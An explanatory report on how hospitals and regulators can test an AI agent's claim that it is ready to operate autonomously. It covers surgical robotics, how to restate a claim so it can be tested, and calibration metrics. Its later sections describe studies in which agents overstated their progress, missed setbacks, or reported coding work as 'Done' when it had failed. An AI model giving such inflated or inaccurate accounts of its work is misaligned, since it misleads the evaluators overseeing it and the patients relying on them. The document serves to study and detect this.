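# Verifying an AI agent's own claims that it is ready for high-stakes physical tasks

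## What a readiness claim is and why it needs checking

A readiness claim is an AI agent's statement that it can now do a particular physical task well enough to be allowed to do it. An agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal by controlling a robot. For example, it might report that it has learned to remove a gallbladder and is ready to operate on patients. A hospital committee, a regulator, or a safety team at the company that built the robot then has to decide whether to let it.

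Approving a robot too early puts a patient under a machine that cannot do the job. Refusing approval can also hurt patients, because surgeons are scarce. In UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the engineer Michael Yip argues that remotely operated and autonomous robots could bring critical operations to patients who now go without them. So the evaluator cannot just refuse every robot, and has to work out how much to trust the claim that it is ready.

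### The program that moves and the program that reports

A trained program called a policy controls the robot during physical work, turning sensor readings (camera images, joint angles and sometimes forces) into movements many times a second. Engineers can train a policy in several ways and often combine them.

Engineers can start by training the program on demonstrations. They record people doing the task, and the training process adjusts the program until its movements match the recorded ones in the same situations. Shanghai MicroPort MedBot trained the AI model behind its Toumai surgical robot on 23,000 recorded surgeries, according to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*. Because competent people make the recordings, problems such as a clip half slipping off rarely appear in them. A program that drifts a little from the usual path can therefore end up in situations that its training barely covered.

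Practice in a simulator avoids some of these problems. A simulator is a program that computes how the robot, its tools and the tissue would move. The policy attempts the task there thousands or millions of times, with no risk to patients. It receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. But the policy adapts to the simulated tissue, including its errors, and may learn techniques that work only in the simulator.

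Real practice has no such errors, but it is slow, it wears out equipment, and a person usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. In surgery, it mostly means bench trials, in which a real robot works on a physical model or on tissue outside a living body. Bench trials have real friction and camera glare, but no heartbeat or breathing.

None of this training requires words, and the words in a readiness claim often come from a different part of the system. In many robots, a language model takes instructions, plans the steps and writes the reports, while a separate policy moves the arms. The Johns Hopkins robot that carried out gallbladder operations on pig organs in 2025 had layers of this kind. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* describes them as a ranked series of algorithms, including language models similar to ChatGPT.

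Suppose a policy has practised clipping a duct. A scoring routine logs each attempt as a success or a failure. The language model then reads the log, or somebody's summary of it, and writes that the robot has learned to clip ducts. An error can enter at any step. The scoring routine may count a clip as placed without checking that it is on the right duct. The log may come from an earlier version of the policy. The language model may turn "91% of attempts" into "reliably". Even without a log, it can write a confident paragraph, because its training text included plenty about surgery and robots.

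Some robots use one network for both talking and moving. This narrows the gap between the system that claims to be ready and the system that does the task, but probably by less than it seems, because training that improves a network's movements does not automatically teach it to describe how good they are. A surgeon who says "I am ready" has at least experienced their own practice, including the mistakes, but agents tend to overestimate their chances of success even on computer tasks where they did all the work themselves.

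### Three claims that sound alike

An AI agent's claim "I have learned to remove a gallbladder" can mean at least three things, and the agent may have good grounds for only one of them.

"I completed the training" means that the training run reached its end, after the number of demonstrations or simulated attempts the engineers planned. Records can quickly confirm or refute this, but they are almost no evidence of skill, because a training run can finish on schedule and still produce a policy that tears tissue.

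When an agent says "I succeed in the simulator", it is reporting a measurement, and the claim is only as reliable as the way success was measured. An evaluator would want to know which cases the policy was tested on, whether it had practised on them before, what counted as success, and who or what counted the successes. Even with good answers to these questions, the result describes performance only on simulated tissue. If the simulated liver is slightly too firm, the policy can learn a grip that works in the simulator but tears a real liver.

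When a robot claims "I will succeed on a patient," it is predicting how it will perform on a person it has never touched. Logs record only what has already happened, so they can't confirm the prediction. Supporting it requires an argument that results from simulation, bench tests and animals apply to this patient, and each step of that argument needs its own support.

Finishing the training does not guarantee a good simulator score, and a good simulator score does not guarantee a safe operation. A bad simulator score does not always predict poor performance in a real operation either, since a policy that learned from recordings of real operations might do badly in a crude simulator and well on real tissue. An agent can move from one claim to the next without writing anything false until the last few words. In the invented example "I trained on 50,000 cases, I succeed in 98% of them, and I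 am ready to operate", the agent gives a fact about the process, then a simulator score, then a forecast. A busy reader will take the first two as proof of the third.

### What makes a task high-stakes

For most robot tasks, discovering that a readiness claim is wrong does little harm: the robot might break a cup, for example. A task is high-stakes when a mistake can do severe harm, the harm is hard to undo, and the mistake is rare enough that a handful of trials could miss it.

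These properties belong to particular steps more than to a robot or a whole operation. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its AI system performed three tasks autonomously in a live animal: holding tissue out of the way, picking up gauze and clipping blood vessels. A robot that drops the gauze can pick it up again, but clipping the wrong vessel can cut off the blood supply to an organ.

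The same distinction affects how to read a success rate. In December 2025, MedBot's Toumai removed the gallbladder of a live pig. Quast reports that it completed 88% of the surgical steps on the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction, so about one step in eight needed more than one attempt. That may be acceptable for pulling tissue aside. But the operation also involved clamping and cutting a bile duct, according to Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig without any human*. A second attempt does little to fix a cut in the wrong place, and we can't tell from the 88% figure which kind of step went wrong.

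Rarity is the property that most often misleads common sense. If a robot causes a certain injury in a share p of its operations, and the operations are independent, the chance that n trials contain no such injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an injury that happens once in 200 operations, 20 trials have about a 90% chance of showing no injury, and it takes roughly 600 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the injury even once. An agent could therefore truthfully cite a short record with no injuries for a robot that hurts one patient in 200.

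### Where surgery stands in late 2026

Surgeons still control robot-assisted operations in hospitals. On the da Vinci systems, for example, a surgeon works the camera and instruments from a console and remains responsible for the procedure (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Nordqvist also cites a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that describes autonomous soft-tissue surgery as at an early stage. The more advanced demonstrations have been on tissue outside the body or in animals.

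In July 2026 a team at the University of California San Diego reported that surgeons had removed gallbladders from live pigs using teleoperated humanoid robots, which copy the movements a person makes at the controls. The surgeons "drove every movement" from a console beside the table, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. The headline of ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could leave the impression that the robots could perform surgery on their own. In one operation a human surgeon assisted a humanoid, and in the other, two humanoids worked side by side. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, so the procedures took much longer than on existing surgical systems, UC San Diego reports. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons at the controls, nonetheless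 judged the humanoid as precise as a purpose-built teleoperated system.

That is decent evidence about the robot's arms and hands, but not about any policy, because the skill came from the surgeons. An agent that later controlled the same robot could not cite the results from the two pigs as evidence of its own ability. Yip wants to build an autonomous surgical assistant and expects large general-purpose AI models to provide the skill, though UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now* adds that this will not happen "anytime in the near future".

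Robots have acted with much more independence in other animal experiments. Besides the MedBot and Hong Kong tests, Quast describes a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that injects into the retina and its veins. It succeeded in every trial, both on pig eyes outside the body and in live animals. Its positioning errors were about 80% smaller than by hand and 55% smaller than by teleoperation. Injecting at a chosen point is a far narrower task than removing an organ, which probably helps explain its success.

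At least one robot has also carried out an autonomous step on a human patient, in this case cutting bone. In 2025, Monogram Technologies announced the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. "Fully autonomous" has a limited meaning here. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* reports that the system uses CT scans to help plan the cuts in advance and to set boundaries that keep the saw away from soft tissue, and that a foot pedal operates the cutting. A person can therefore still decide when the saw runs. Bone suits this approach better than a gallbladder does because it keeps the shape it had in the scan.

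In February, Zimmer Biomet (2026), the implant maker that bought Monogram, stated that a "surgeon-guided, fully autonomous" version of the robot was still in clinical trials. MedTech Dive reported that the company's managers had earlier told investors to expect a launch in late 2027 or early 2028. On 6 November, Zimmer Biomet (2026) named the approach "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" and presented it as a new category of technology. Because guidance and autonomy imply different degrees of machine control, an evaluator would have to ask which decisions the surgeon makes and which the machine makes.

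Eye surgery is moving in the same direction more gradually. Horizon Surgical has already tested a cataract robot on people. Its AI identifies the tissues inside the eye and guides the movements of the arms. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes improvements in the AI as enabling more automation.

In all of these cases, people made the readiness claims. Monogram's founder, Douglas Unis, called the first knee operation "flawless" and said that watching it was "the final validation I needed". That was one operation, and even the full trial of 102 would have about a 60% chance of missing an injury that occurs once in 200 operations. If a surgeon with a stake in the product can become that confident after a single good result, an agent's confidence deserves at least as much scrutiny, and nobody yet has a clinical track record of agents' own claims to compare it with.

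### Why surgeons are a useful comparison, and where it fails

Surgery, unlike robotics, has long experience of deciding who may operate. Hospitals check a surgeon's training, licence and past record before permitting particular procedures, rather than taking the surgeon's word. This process is called credentialing. Researchers have also measured how well surgeons judge themselves and how well their simulator scores predict their work on patients. An evaluator facing a readiness claim has much the same questions and can borrow both the methods and the numbers.

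The main limit of borrowing tests from surgery is that they rely on unstated assumptions about the person taking them. A simulator exam in clipping and cutting measures only those skills. Examiners assume that a trainee who passes will also notice unexpected bleeding, stop when the anatomy looks wrong, and hear the anaesthetist. This is usually a safe assumption, because nearly everyone who reaches the exam has hands, eyes and ears, and has spent years training in operating theatres.

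Agents have no such shared background. Their bodies differ. The San Diego humanoids stand five feet tall, weigh 60 pounds and needed adapters to hold ordinary surgical tools, while a specialised surgical system weighs about 1,800 pounds and has three or four arms. A policy trained on one of these machines may be useless on the other. Their training differs even more. A policy could place every clip perfectly and have no response to a sudden bleed, which would be bizarre in a human trainee, so someone has to test an agent's response to bleeding as well.

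## Turning the claim into something that can be tested

A readiness claim can be hard to prove wrong. In a hypothetical example, an agent that controls a surgical robot reports that, after 40,000 simulated runs, it can clip and divide the duct and artery of the gallbladder. It says it is 97% confident and asks to work alone.

Suppose the hospital agrees, and the robot places every clip correctly but tears the patient's liver. The developers can reply that the claim was only about clipping. If the robot cuts the wrong duct in a patient with unusual anatomy, they can reply that nobody promised it could handle unusual anatomy.

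An evaluator can prevent these evasions by rewriting the claim before testing starts. The new version has to specify the task, the patients and equipment it covers, what counts as success, which errors are serious, how often they may happen, how closely a surgeon will watch, the exact software and hardware, and the evidence behind the claim.

### The task and the patients it covers

The gallbladder stores bile. The cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, which runs from the liver to the gut, and the cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct and the cystic artery with clips and cuts them.

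"Clip and divide" could mean finding both tubes in an untouched abdomen, or just closing the jaws where a surgeon points. The Johns Hopkins robot's task fell between the two. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot, which did only the clipping and cutting, had a 100% success rate "without human intervention" on eight pig gallbladders that were new to it. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, for which people first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. The paper divides the rest of the work into 17 tasks: gripping the gallbladder, putting three clips on the left tube and cutting it, doing the same to the right tube, and returning to a home position after each clip or cut.

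A policy can learn to clip the left tube, which is usually the cystic duct, without learning to recognise a duct. This gap is serious because more than 90% of surgical bile duct injuries come from mistaking one structure for another, according to *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues, 2026). If a readiness claim leaves out who identifies the tubes, the agent can take credit for a safe operation when a surgeon did the hardest part.

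The next field covers anatomy, equipment and conditions. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of their pig tissues for reasons such as the artery branching or crossing the duct. That is fine for a dataset, but human anatomy varies too. Triantafyllou and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found a typical artery in 86% of patients and a typical duct in 89%. Results varied widely between studies, but if the pooled figures are right, a policy that needs both to be typical would suit between 75% and 86% of patients, depending on how often the two variations occur together.

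Surgeons may discover unusual anatomy only during the operation, so the evaluator needs a rule for excluding patients before the first clip. Otherwise the developers can wait for a failure and then declare that patient out of scope. Surgeons already use a suitable check called the critical view of safety. The surgeon clears the triangle between the cystic duct, the main bile duct and the liver, frees the lower third of the gallbladder, and confirms that exactly two structures enter it. Surgeons can't achieve this view in around 10% of cases, according to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*.

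A short claim can leave out equipment that made the task easier. In Hansen and colleagues' setup, a third robot arm held the gallbladder almost vertical, a custom rack supported the tissue, a clamp kept bile from leaking out, and the instruments carried extra cameras. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood. This is useful evidence about how the robot handles a change in appearance, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a cut vessel. If the claim omits these conditions, a policy that depends on a rack and a clamp can seem ready for a patient.

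### Success and serious errors

If success means only that both tubes end up cut, a policy that tears the liver in the process counts as successful. A simulator can easily end up with this kind of scoring, because a program can detect a cut more easily than it can judge tissue damage. Human examiners score task completion and tissue handling separately. *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics* (Steigerwald, Park and colleagues, 2015) reproduces GOALS, a rating scale for keyhole surgery. On this scale, a trainee who finishes without prompting gets full marks for autonomy but can still get the lowest mark for tissue handling.

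The definition of success also has to cover mistakes that the robot corrects. In one video on the *SRT-H* page, the clip applier wrongly targets both tubes, and the system's planner redirects it to one. Catching the mistake is a strength, but the mistake would have been dangerous if the clip had closed. An evaluator can count the attempt as a success and still log the near miss.

The test also needs a rule for cases where the agent stops to ask for help. The evaluator should count these separately, because a policy that called the surgeon in every operation would never hurt anyone but would be useless.

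A serious error is an action or omission that injures the patient badly enough to require treatment beyond the planned operation, or that would have done so if nobody had stepped in. The definition includes prevented injuries because an alert supervisor could otherwise make a dangerous robot look safe. For the invented claim, serious errors include closing a clip or scissors on the wrong structure, cutting a tube before clips have sealed it, leaving a clip that leaks, and tearing the liver or bowel badly enough to require repair.

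Cutting the main bile duct is the error surgeons fear most in gallbladder removal. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety* lists complex reconstruction, recurrent infection and shorter survival among the possible consequences. But an evaluator who counted only this error would miss milder injuries and bile leaks. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives human surgeons' rates as about 0.15–0.36% for major bile duct injuries and 0.4–1.5% when milder injuries and leaks are included. An agent that can choose its own definition of error after the trials can therefore cut its reported error rate by two-thirds or more without operating any better.

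### The 1% limit and the 97% confidence

The evaluator in the example sets a limit of one serious error per 100 operations, which is generous. Surgeons cause a bile duct injury of any kind in about 0.4% of planned operations and a major one in 0.1%, according to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a rate of 0.09% when surgeons achieve the critical view, and the robot would operate on those patients. The 1% limit also covers liver tears, bleeding and errors that a supervisor prevented, so the comparison is not exact. A hospital could reasonably add a stricter limit for bile duct injuries alone.

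Without a limit on serious errors, the developers can call any error rate acceptable after seeing it. The limit has to apply to whole operations, because if each of the 17 tasks carried an independent 1% risk of a serious error, about 16% of operations would include at least one. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. A policy that makes a serious error in 10% of difficult cases and never in easy ones will average 1% if a tenth of the cases are difficult. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring the limit to hold in each group that the claim covers.

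The 97% could be the share of the agent's simulated runs that succeeded, which is a score rather than a forecast. It could also be the chance that the next operation succeeds. The agent would then expect three failures per 100 operations, and it would exceed the limit if more than a third of them were serious. Or it could be the agent's confidence that its true rate of serious errors is no higher than 1%. Only the last meaning supports the request, so the evaluator should ask the agent again how confident it is, this time in that specific statement. The example assumes that the agent repeats 97%.

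### What "alone" means

Surgical training has a way to grade how closely trainees need watching that doesn't depend on their own confidence. In July 2023 the American Board of Surgery introduced entrustable professional activities for general surgery trainees. These are units of work that a supervisor can observe directly, such as treating gallbladder disease. According to the Board, the supervisor uses what they have just seen to choose one of four levels, based on how much they would trust the trainee next time.

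The best-known scale for robots comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which adapted the idea from self-driving cars. The table shows it alongside the trainee levels in the American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with Gallbladder Disease*.

| Level | Surgical trainee | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such level | No autonomy: the robot follows the surgeon's commands |
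| 1 | Limited participation: the supervisor shows and tells | Robot assistance: the surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restricts movement |
| 2 | Direct supervision: the supervisor actively helps throughout | Task autonomy: the surgeon starts a task, such as a row of stitches, then monitors it and intervenes if necessary |
| 3 | Indirect supervision: the supervisor helps passively, and may only check in on routine cases | Conditional autonomy: a human selects or approves the robot's strategy, and the robot works without close oversight |
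| 4 | Practice ready: the supervisor comes on request | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
| 5 | No such level | Full autonomy: the robot needs no human |

The matching numbers are misleading because a trainee's level reflects how much help that person needed, while a robot's level describes which decisions its designers let it make. A robot can therefore have level 4 autonomy and still perform surgery badly. Yang and colleagues compare a level 4 robot to a resident (a surgeon in training) operating under a senior surgeon, but residents can be at any of the four trainee levels, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the senior surgeon should be helping with the operation or available in an office.

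The trainee levels also cover much more than clipping. A level 3 trainee can already place clips accurately without help, at least in routine cases, but "will not recognize abnormalities". At level 4, the trainee must adapt to unusual anatomy and change the operation when the plan fails. So even a perfect clipping record would not earn a human the freedom the agent claims to be ready for.

Occasional supervision is also riskier with a robot than with a trainee, because the robot's policy may not detect a problem and call for help as a trainee would. A supervisor who checks every ten minutes can't stop the robot from closing a clip on the wrong duct between checks.

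Later versions of the robot scale have not settled these problems. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared: 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Its scale starts at 1, so it has no separate level for the remotely operated robots that Yang and colleagues put at 0. It places a bone-milling robot at level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* uses another version that calls level 3 "supervised autonomy", although a level 3 robot on the original scale works without close oversight. Lee and colleagues' level 3 includes a robot that harvests hair follicles, and they warn that the levels do not fully classify risk, which depends on the procedure.

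A readiness claim therefore needs to state both how closely a surgeon will watch and who makes which decisions. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) specifies the second part well, using four functions from a technical standard: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Its proposed assistant suggests movements, watches the tissue and carries out small manoeuvres within set limits. The surgeon makes the task-level choices and can override it immediately. The invented agent's request is to perform all four functions with nobody watching, which is much more than "alone" suggests. If a claim omits these details, developers can test a robot with a surgeon ready to stop it, then use the results to justify running it without one.

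### The version and the evidence

The system that asks for permission may differ from the one that did the practice runs, because engineers may have retrained the policy, replaced the language model or moved a camera. These changes won't show in the product name and may not show in official paperwork. Lee and colleagues found three surgical robots whose makers advertised AI features that did not appear in the FDA summaries. To check that the version tested is the one that will operate, the evaluator should record version numbers for every part and a checksum for the software, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does.

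The last field is the evidence, which here is 40,000 simulated runs. How much the runs differed matters more than how many there were. The Johns Hopkins dataset contains over 18,000 demonstrations from only 34 gallbladders, an average of more than 500 per gallbladder. To keep the tissue intact, the team mostly used clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. This is a sensible way to teach movements, but the dataset contains far fewer real cuts than its size suggests. Similarly, the 40,000 runs could be 1,000 attempts on each of 40 simulated patients. Some or all of them may also have been practice, during which the policy was still changing.

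Real tissue provides better evidence per trial, but a small number of trials limits what it can prove. A policy that made a serious error in 10% of operations would still have a 43% chance of completing eight without one. Results from one setting also may not carry over to another. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) states that, for scores used to assess human surgeons, evidence for one purpose, task or population does not automatically transfer to another. The evaluator can check none of this if the claim leaves out where its evidence came from.

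The table shows the invented claim after the evaluator has rewritten it and the developers have supplied what the agent left out.

| Field | What the agent reported | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clip and divide the duct and artery | After a surgeon has exposed both tubes, identify each one, put three clips on it and cut between the second and third. Stop and call the surgeon if in doubt. |
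| Anatomy, equipment and conditions | Nothing | Adults having planned gallstone surgery, with one cystic duct, one cystic artery and little inflammation. A surgeon confirms the critical view before the first clip. The robot uses only the listed instruments and cameras, with no rack or clamp. |
| Success | Nothing | The robot seals and cuts both tubes without a serious error or a takeover (a supervisor's action replacing its own). The evaluator counts stops separately. |
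| Serious errors | Nothing | Any action or omission that causes an injury needing treatment beyond the planned operation, or would have done so if nobody had stepped in. |
| Highest acceptable rate | "97% confident", with no limit | Serious errors in at most 1% of operations. The agent is 97% confident that its true rate is within this limit. |
| Supervision | Alone | Practice ready: the policy makes and monitors every clip and cut, with a surgeon on call but not watching. |
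| Version | Nothing | One fixed combination of policy, language model and robot, with version numbers and checksums. |
| Evidence | 40,000 simulated runs | 40,000 simulated runs, divided into practice and testing, with the number of different simulated patients. No trials on real tissue. |

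## How far an agent's own report can be trusted

The rewritten claim still includes an unchecked number, the agent's 97% confidence that it makes serious errors in at most 1% of operations. How far to trust that number depends on how often similar statements have proved right. Researchers have measured this for AI agents in simulated homes, in software work and, to a small extent, on real robots.

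### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the statement proves right. If an agent says "90%" on 100 occasions, it should be right on about 90 of them. The usual measure of how far it misses is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the statements by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare confidence with results in each bin:

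ECE = Σ p(b) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here p(b) is the share of all statements that fall in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that were correct, and conf(b) is the agent's average confidence in them. A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0%.

Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its right statements from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which compares every right statement with every wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

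An agent can score very well on AUROC and terribly on ECE. Suppose it forecasts ten attempts at placing a clip. It gives five attempts a 95% chance of success, and all five succeed. It gives the other five an 85% chance, and all five fail. Its AUROC is 100% because, in all 25 pairings of a success with a failure, it was more confident about the success. But an evaluator who relied on the 85% forecasts would have been wrong every time. The agent's ECE is 45%, because half its forecasts are 5 points too low and the other half are 85 points too high.

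A developer who advertises a low ECE may still have an agent that can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of predicting whether a robot policy would succeed at simulated tasks. Guessing the average success rate every time had the lowest ECE, 1.7%, but its AUROC was exactly 50%, no better than chance. The paper's own method had a worse ECE, 6.2%, but an AUROC of 88%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the choice of bins can also distort ECE.

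Both measures need many claims. A single claim made with 97% confidence turns out right or wrong, and neither result reveals much about calibration. The evaluator therefore has to check how agents' other claims turned out, preferably claims about physical tasks.

### Reports from simulated household tasks

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing such claims. The study gave eight current AI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, control of a simulated body in simulated homes. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, ranging from simple gestures to sequences such as finding bread, eating it and lying down. In each round, the model received one image from the body's viewpoint and a text description of itself and the objects in view, then chose one of 42 actions, such as picking something up or opening a door.

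The researchers also programmed disturbances. A door might not open, the body might stop halfway to its target, or an object might drop from its hand. These events produced no error message, although most were visible in the next image. About half of the 800 attempts included at least one disturbance.

Before each task, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet. During the task, it kept reporting which requirements it had met, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and what it now expected to achieve. At the end, it reviewed what it had done. It stated its confidence in every report, and a program checked the reports against the true state of the simulation. A list of requirements counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

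All eight models were generally overconfident. Late in a task, they overestimated the share of requirements they had met by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, more than they had near the start. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model is usually right early on to say that nothing is finished, but later has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. The models at first forecast close to complete success and lowered their forecasts towards the actual result as the task went on, but even their reviews at the end were generally too optimistic.

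The table gives the range across the eight models for each type of report. The last column shows ECE after a statistical correction described later in this section.

| Report | ECE | AUROC | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 14.4–55.2% | 71.5–87.2% | 7.3–13.4% |
| Progress so far | 4.6–22.8% | 63.3–93.4% | 3.7–9.3% |
| Effect of the last action | 5.6–30.3% | 53.5–83.0% | 0.03–7.0% |
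| Forecast during the task | 9.2–44.5% | 72.0–81.5% | 4.0–8.4% |
| Review after the task | 9.2–35.4% | 68.9–86.5% | 8.6–13.9% |

The top row, the forecast before the task, is the most relevant to a readiness claim because the evaluator also has to decide before the robot operates. This forecast had the worst calibration of the five types of report for all eight models. The AUROC figures are better because the models tended to be more confident about the tasks they went on to complete, even though their confidence estimates were far too high.

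These results show how often a model detects that its action failed, but the tasks were chores in a simulator with ready-made actions, so they can't show whether a model would detect that it had closed a clip too loosely. Detecting a failure is probably harder in an operating theatre, where no text list identifies the objects in view.

### False progress and missed setbacks

The models recognised real progress fairly well. When they misjudged the last action, they had usually either reported progress when nothing had changed or missed a setback.

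Yang and colleagues wrote criteria for four causes of false progress reports, but GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, sorted the cases, so the shares are only a rough guide. The most common cause for some models was acting on the wrong object, which accounted for 71% of false progress reports from GPT-6 Luna. A model that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine, with 96% confidence that this was progress. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the main cause, at 54%, was counting an action that did not meet the task's conditions, such as sitting down before closing the door when the instructions required closing it first. Models also counted preparation, such as opening a cupboard to search it, and conditions that were already met.

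Models made similar errors after setbacks. When a disturbance made one model drop its bread, it inferred from its empty hand that it had finished eating, even though the bread was visible on the floor and the hunger reading had not changed. Another model dropped a mop it needed and reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

A surgical robot could make the same mistakes. Neatly clipping the main bile duct would be a wrong-object error, and failing to notice a clip sliding off would be a missed setback. A log of completed actions would show neither mistake.

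For all eight models, reports of progress were less accurate than reports of no change, but the models did not lower their confidence to match. An evaluator therefore has more reason to believe an agent that reports no change than one that reports progress. False reports of progress also affected forecasts. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its expected completion rose by an average of 31 points, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.

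### Larger gaps in software work

Tests on programming tasks have found even more overconfidence. It is easy to measure on these tasks because they have clear pass marks, though they are not physical.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked separate agents running the same model to estimate the chance of success. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but agents reviewing its finished work put its chances at 77% on average. The figures were 35% and 73% for GPT, and 27% and 61% for Claude. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

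Forecasts made before the attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though reviewers saw the finished code. AUROC was 62% before and 58% after for GPT, 64% and 55% for Claude, and 53% and 51% for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences are not statistically significant, but one case suggests how they could arise. Before an attempt, an agent gave a 45% chance of success and named the technical detail most likely to go wrong. After seeing plausible code, the reviewer gave 82%, and the code failed. An agent might similarly overrate a robot's work after seeing a smooth recording of it.

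Asking the reviewer to look for faults before estimating the chance of success produced the best calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 42% to 30% for GPT, from 66% to 53% for Gemini and from 37% to 24% for Claude. With the ordinary review, agents gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. Looking for faults first cut this share to 45%. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code, so the model got no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed attempts than for successful ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

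A second opinion from another AI did not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the attempts about whether the code would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Agents can also be confident about a trained policy that barely works. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents AI research problems, including one about improving how policies learn to move simulated bodies. One agent reported "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was trying to beat. It made optimistic statements after changing the code or launching a new job, without a test to support them. The experiment used no real robot, but it had the familiar arrangement of a language model describing a separate policy that it had never properly checked.

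Real test results can support a false report too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success made up 69% of the unfaithful claims. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The hypothetical surgical agent's 40,000 simulated runs could mislead in the same way.

### Looking inside the model

If an agent's words are unreliable, an evaluator could try to predict success from the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded these numbers in three small open models and trained simple statistical predictors on them. The best predictor in each setting had an AUROC of 70% to 84%, compared with 58% to 80% for the best method that used only the models' outputs.

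This is promising, because an internal signal might reveal doubt that the agent leaves out of its written report. But the tasks involved shell commands, databases and Python, and the predictors were trained on hundreds of attempts with known outcomes. A predictor for surgery would need a similar collection of successful and failed attempts.

*CalVLA* (2026) points out that copying demonstrations does not explicitly teach a robot policy whether its behaviour will succeed. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe their study as the first of calibration in policies that turn images and instructions into movements. They found miscalibration and proposed two simple corrections.

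Huang and colleagues tested their method, which also reads internal states, on a real robot arm. The arm made 151 attempts at placing a cup on a table, putting a toy duck in a cooker or folding a towel. ECE averaged about 10% and was worst for the towel, at 16%. They also reported the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.053 for the cup, 0.155 for the duck and 0.271 for the towel. Always giving a task's actual success rate as the confidence would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the success rate in advance. Still, the results give no clear sign that the method could pick out failures on a real robot, as it did in simulation.

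### What a claim of readiness is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a claim of readiness should change the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the robot is ready, because three in ten similar robots have passed their tests. Suppose also that agents of this kind say "ready" 95% of the time when the robot is ready and 80% of the time when it isn't. These figures are hypothetical, but 80% is not far from the 72% of failures that Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviewers rated as likely successes.

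Out of 1,000 such robots, 300 are ready, and 285 of their agents say so. The other 700 are not ready, but 560 of their agents also say "ready". That makes 845 claims, of which 285 are true:

P(ready | claim) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) ≈ 0.34

The claim raises the probability that the agent is ready only from 30% to about 34%, because unready agents make it almost as often as ready ones. The agent's figure of 97% adds nothing unless unready agents are less likely to give such a high number.

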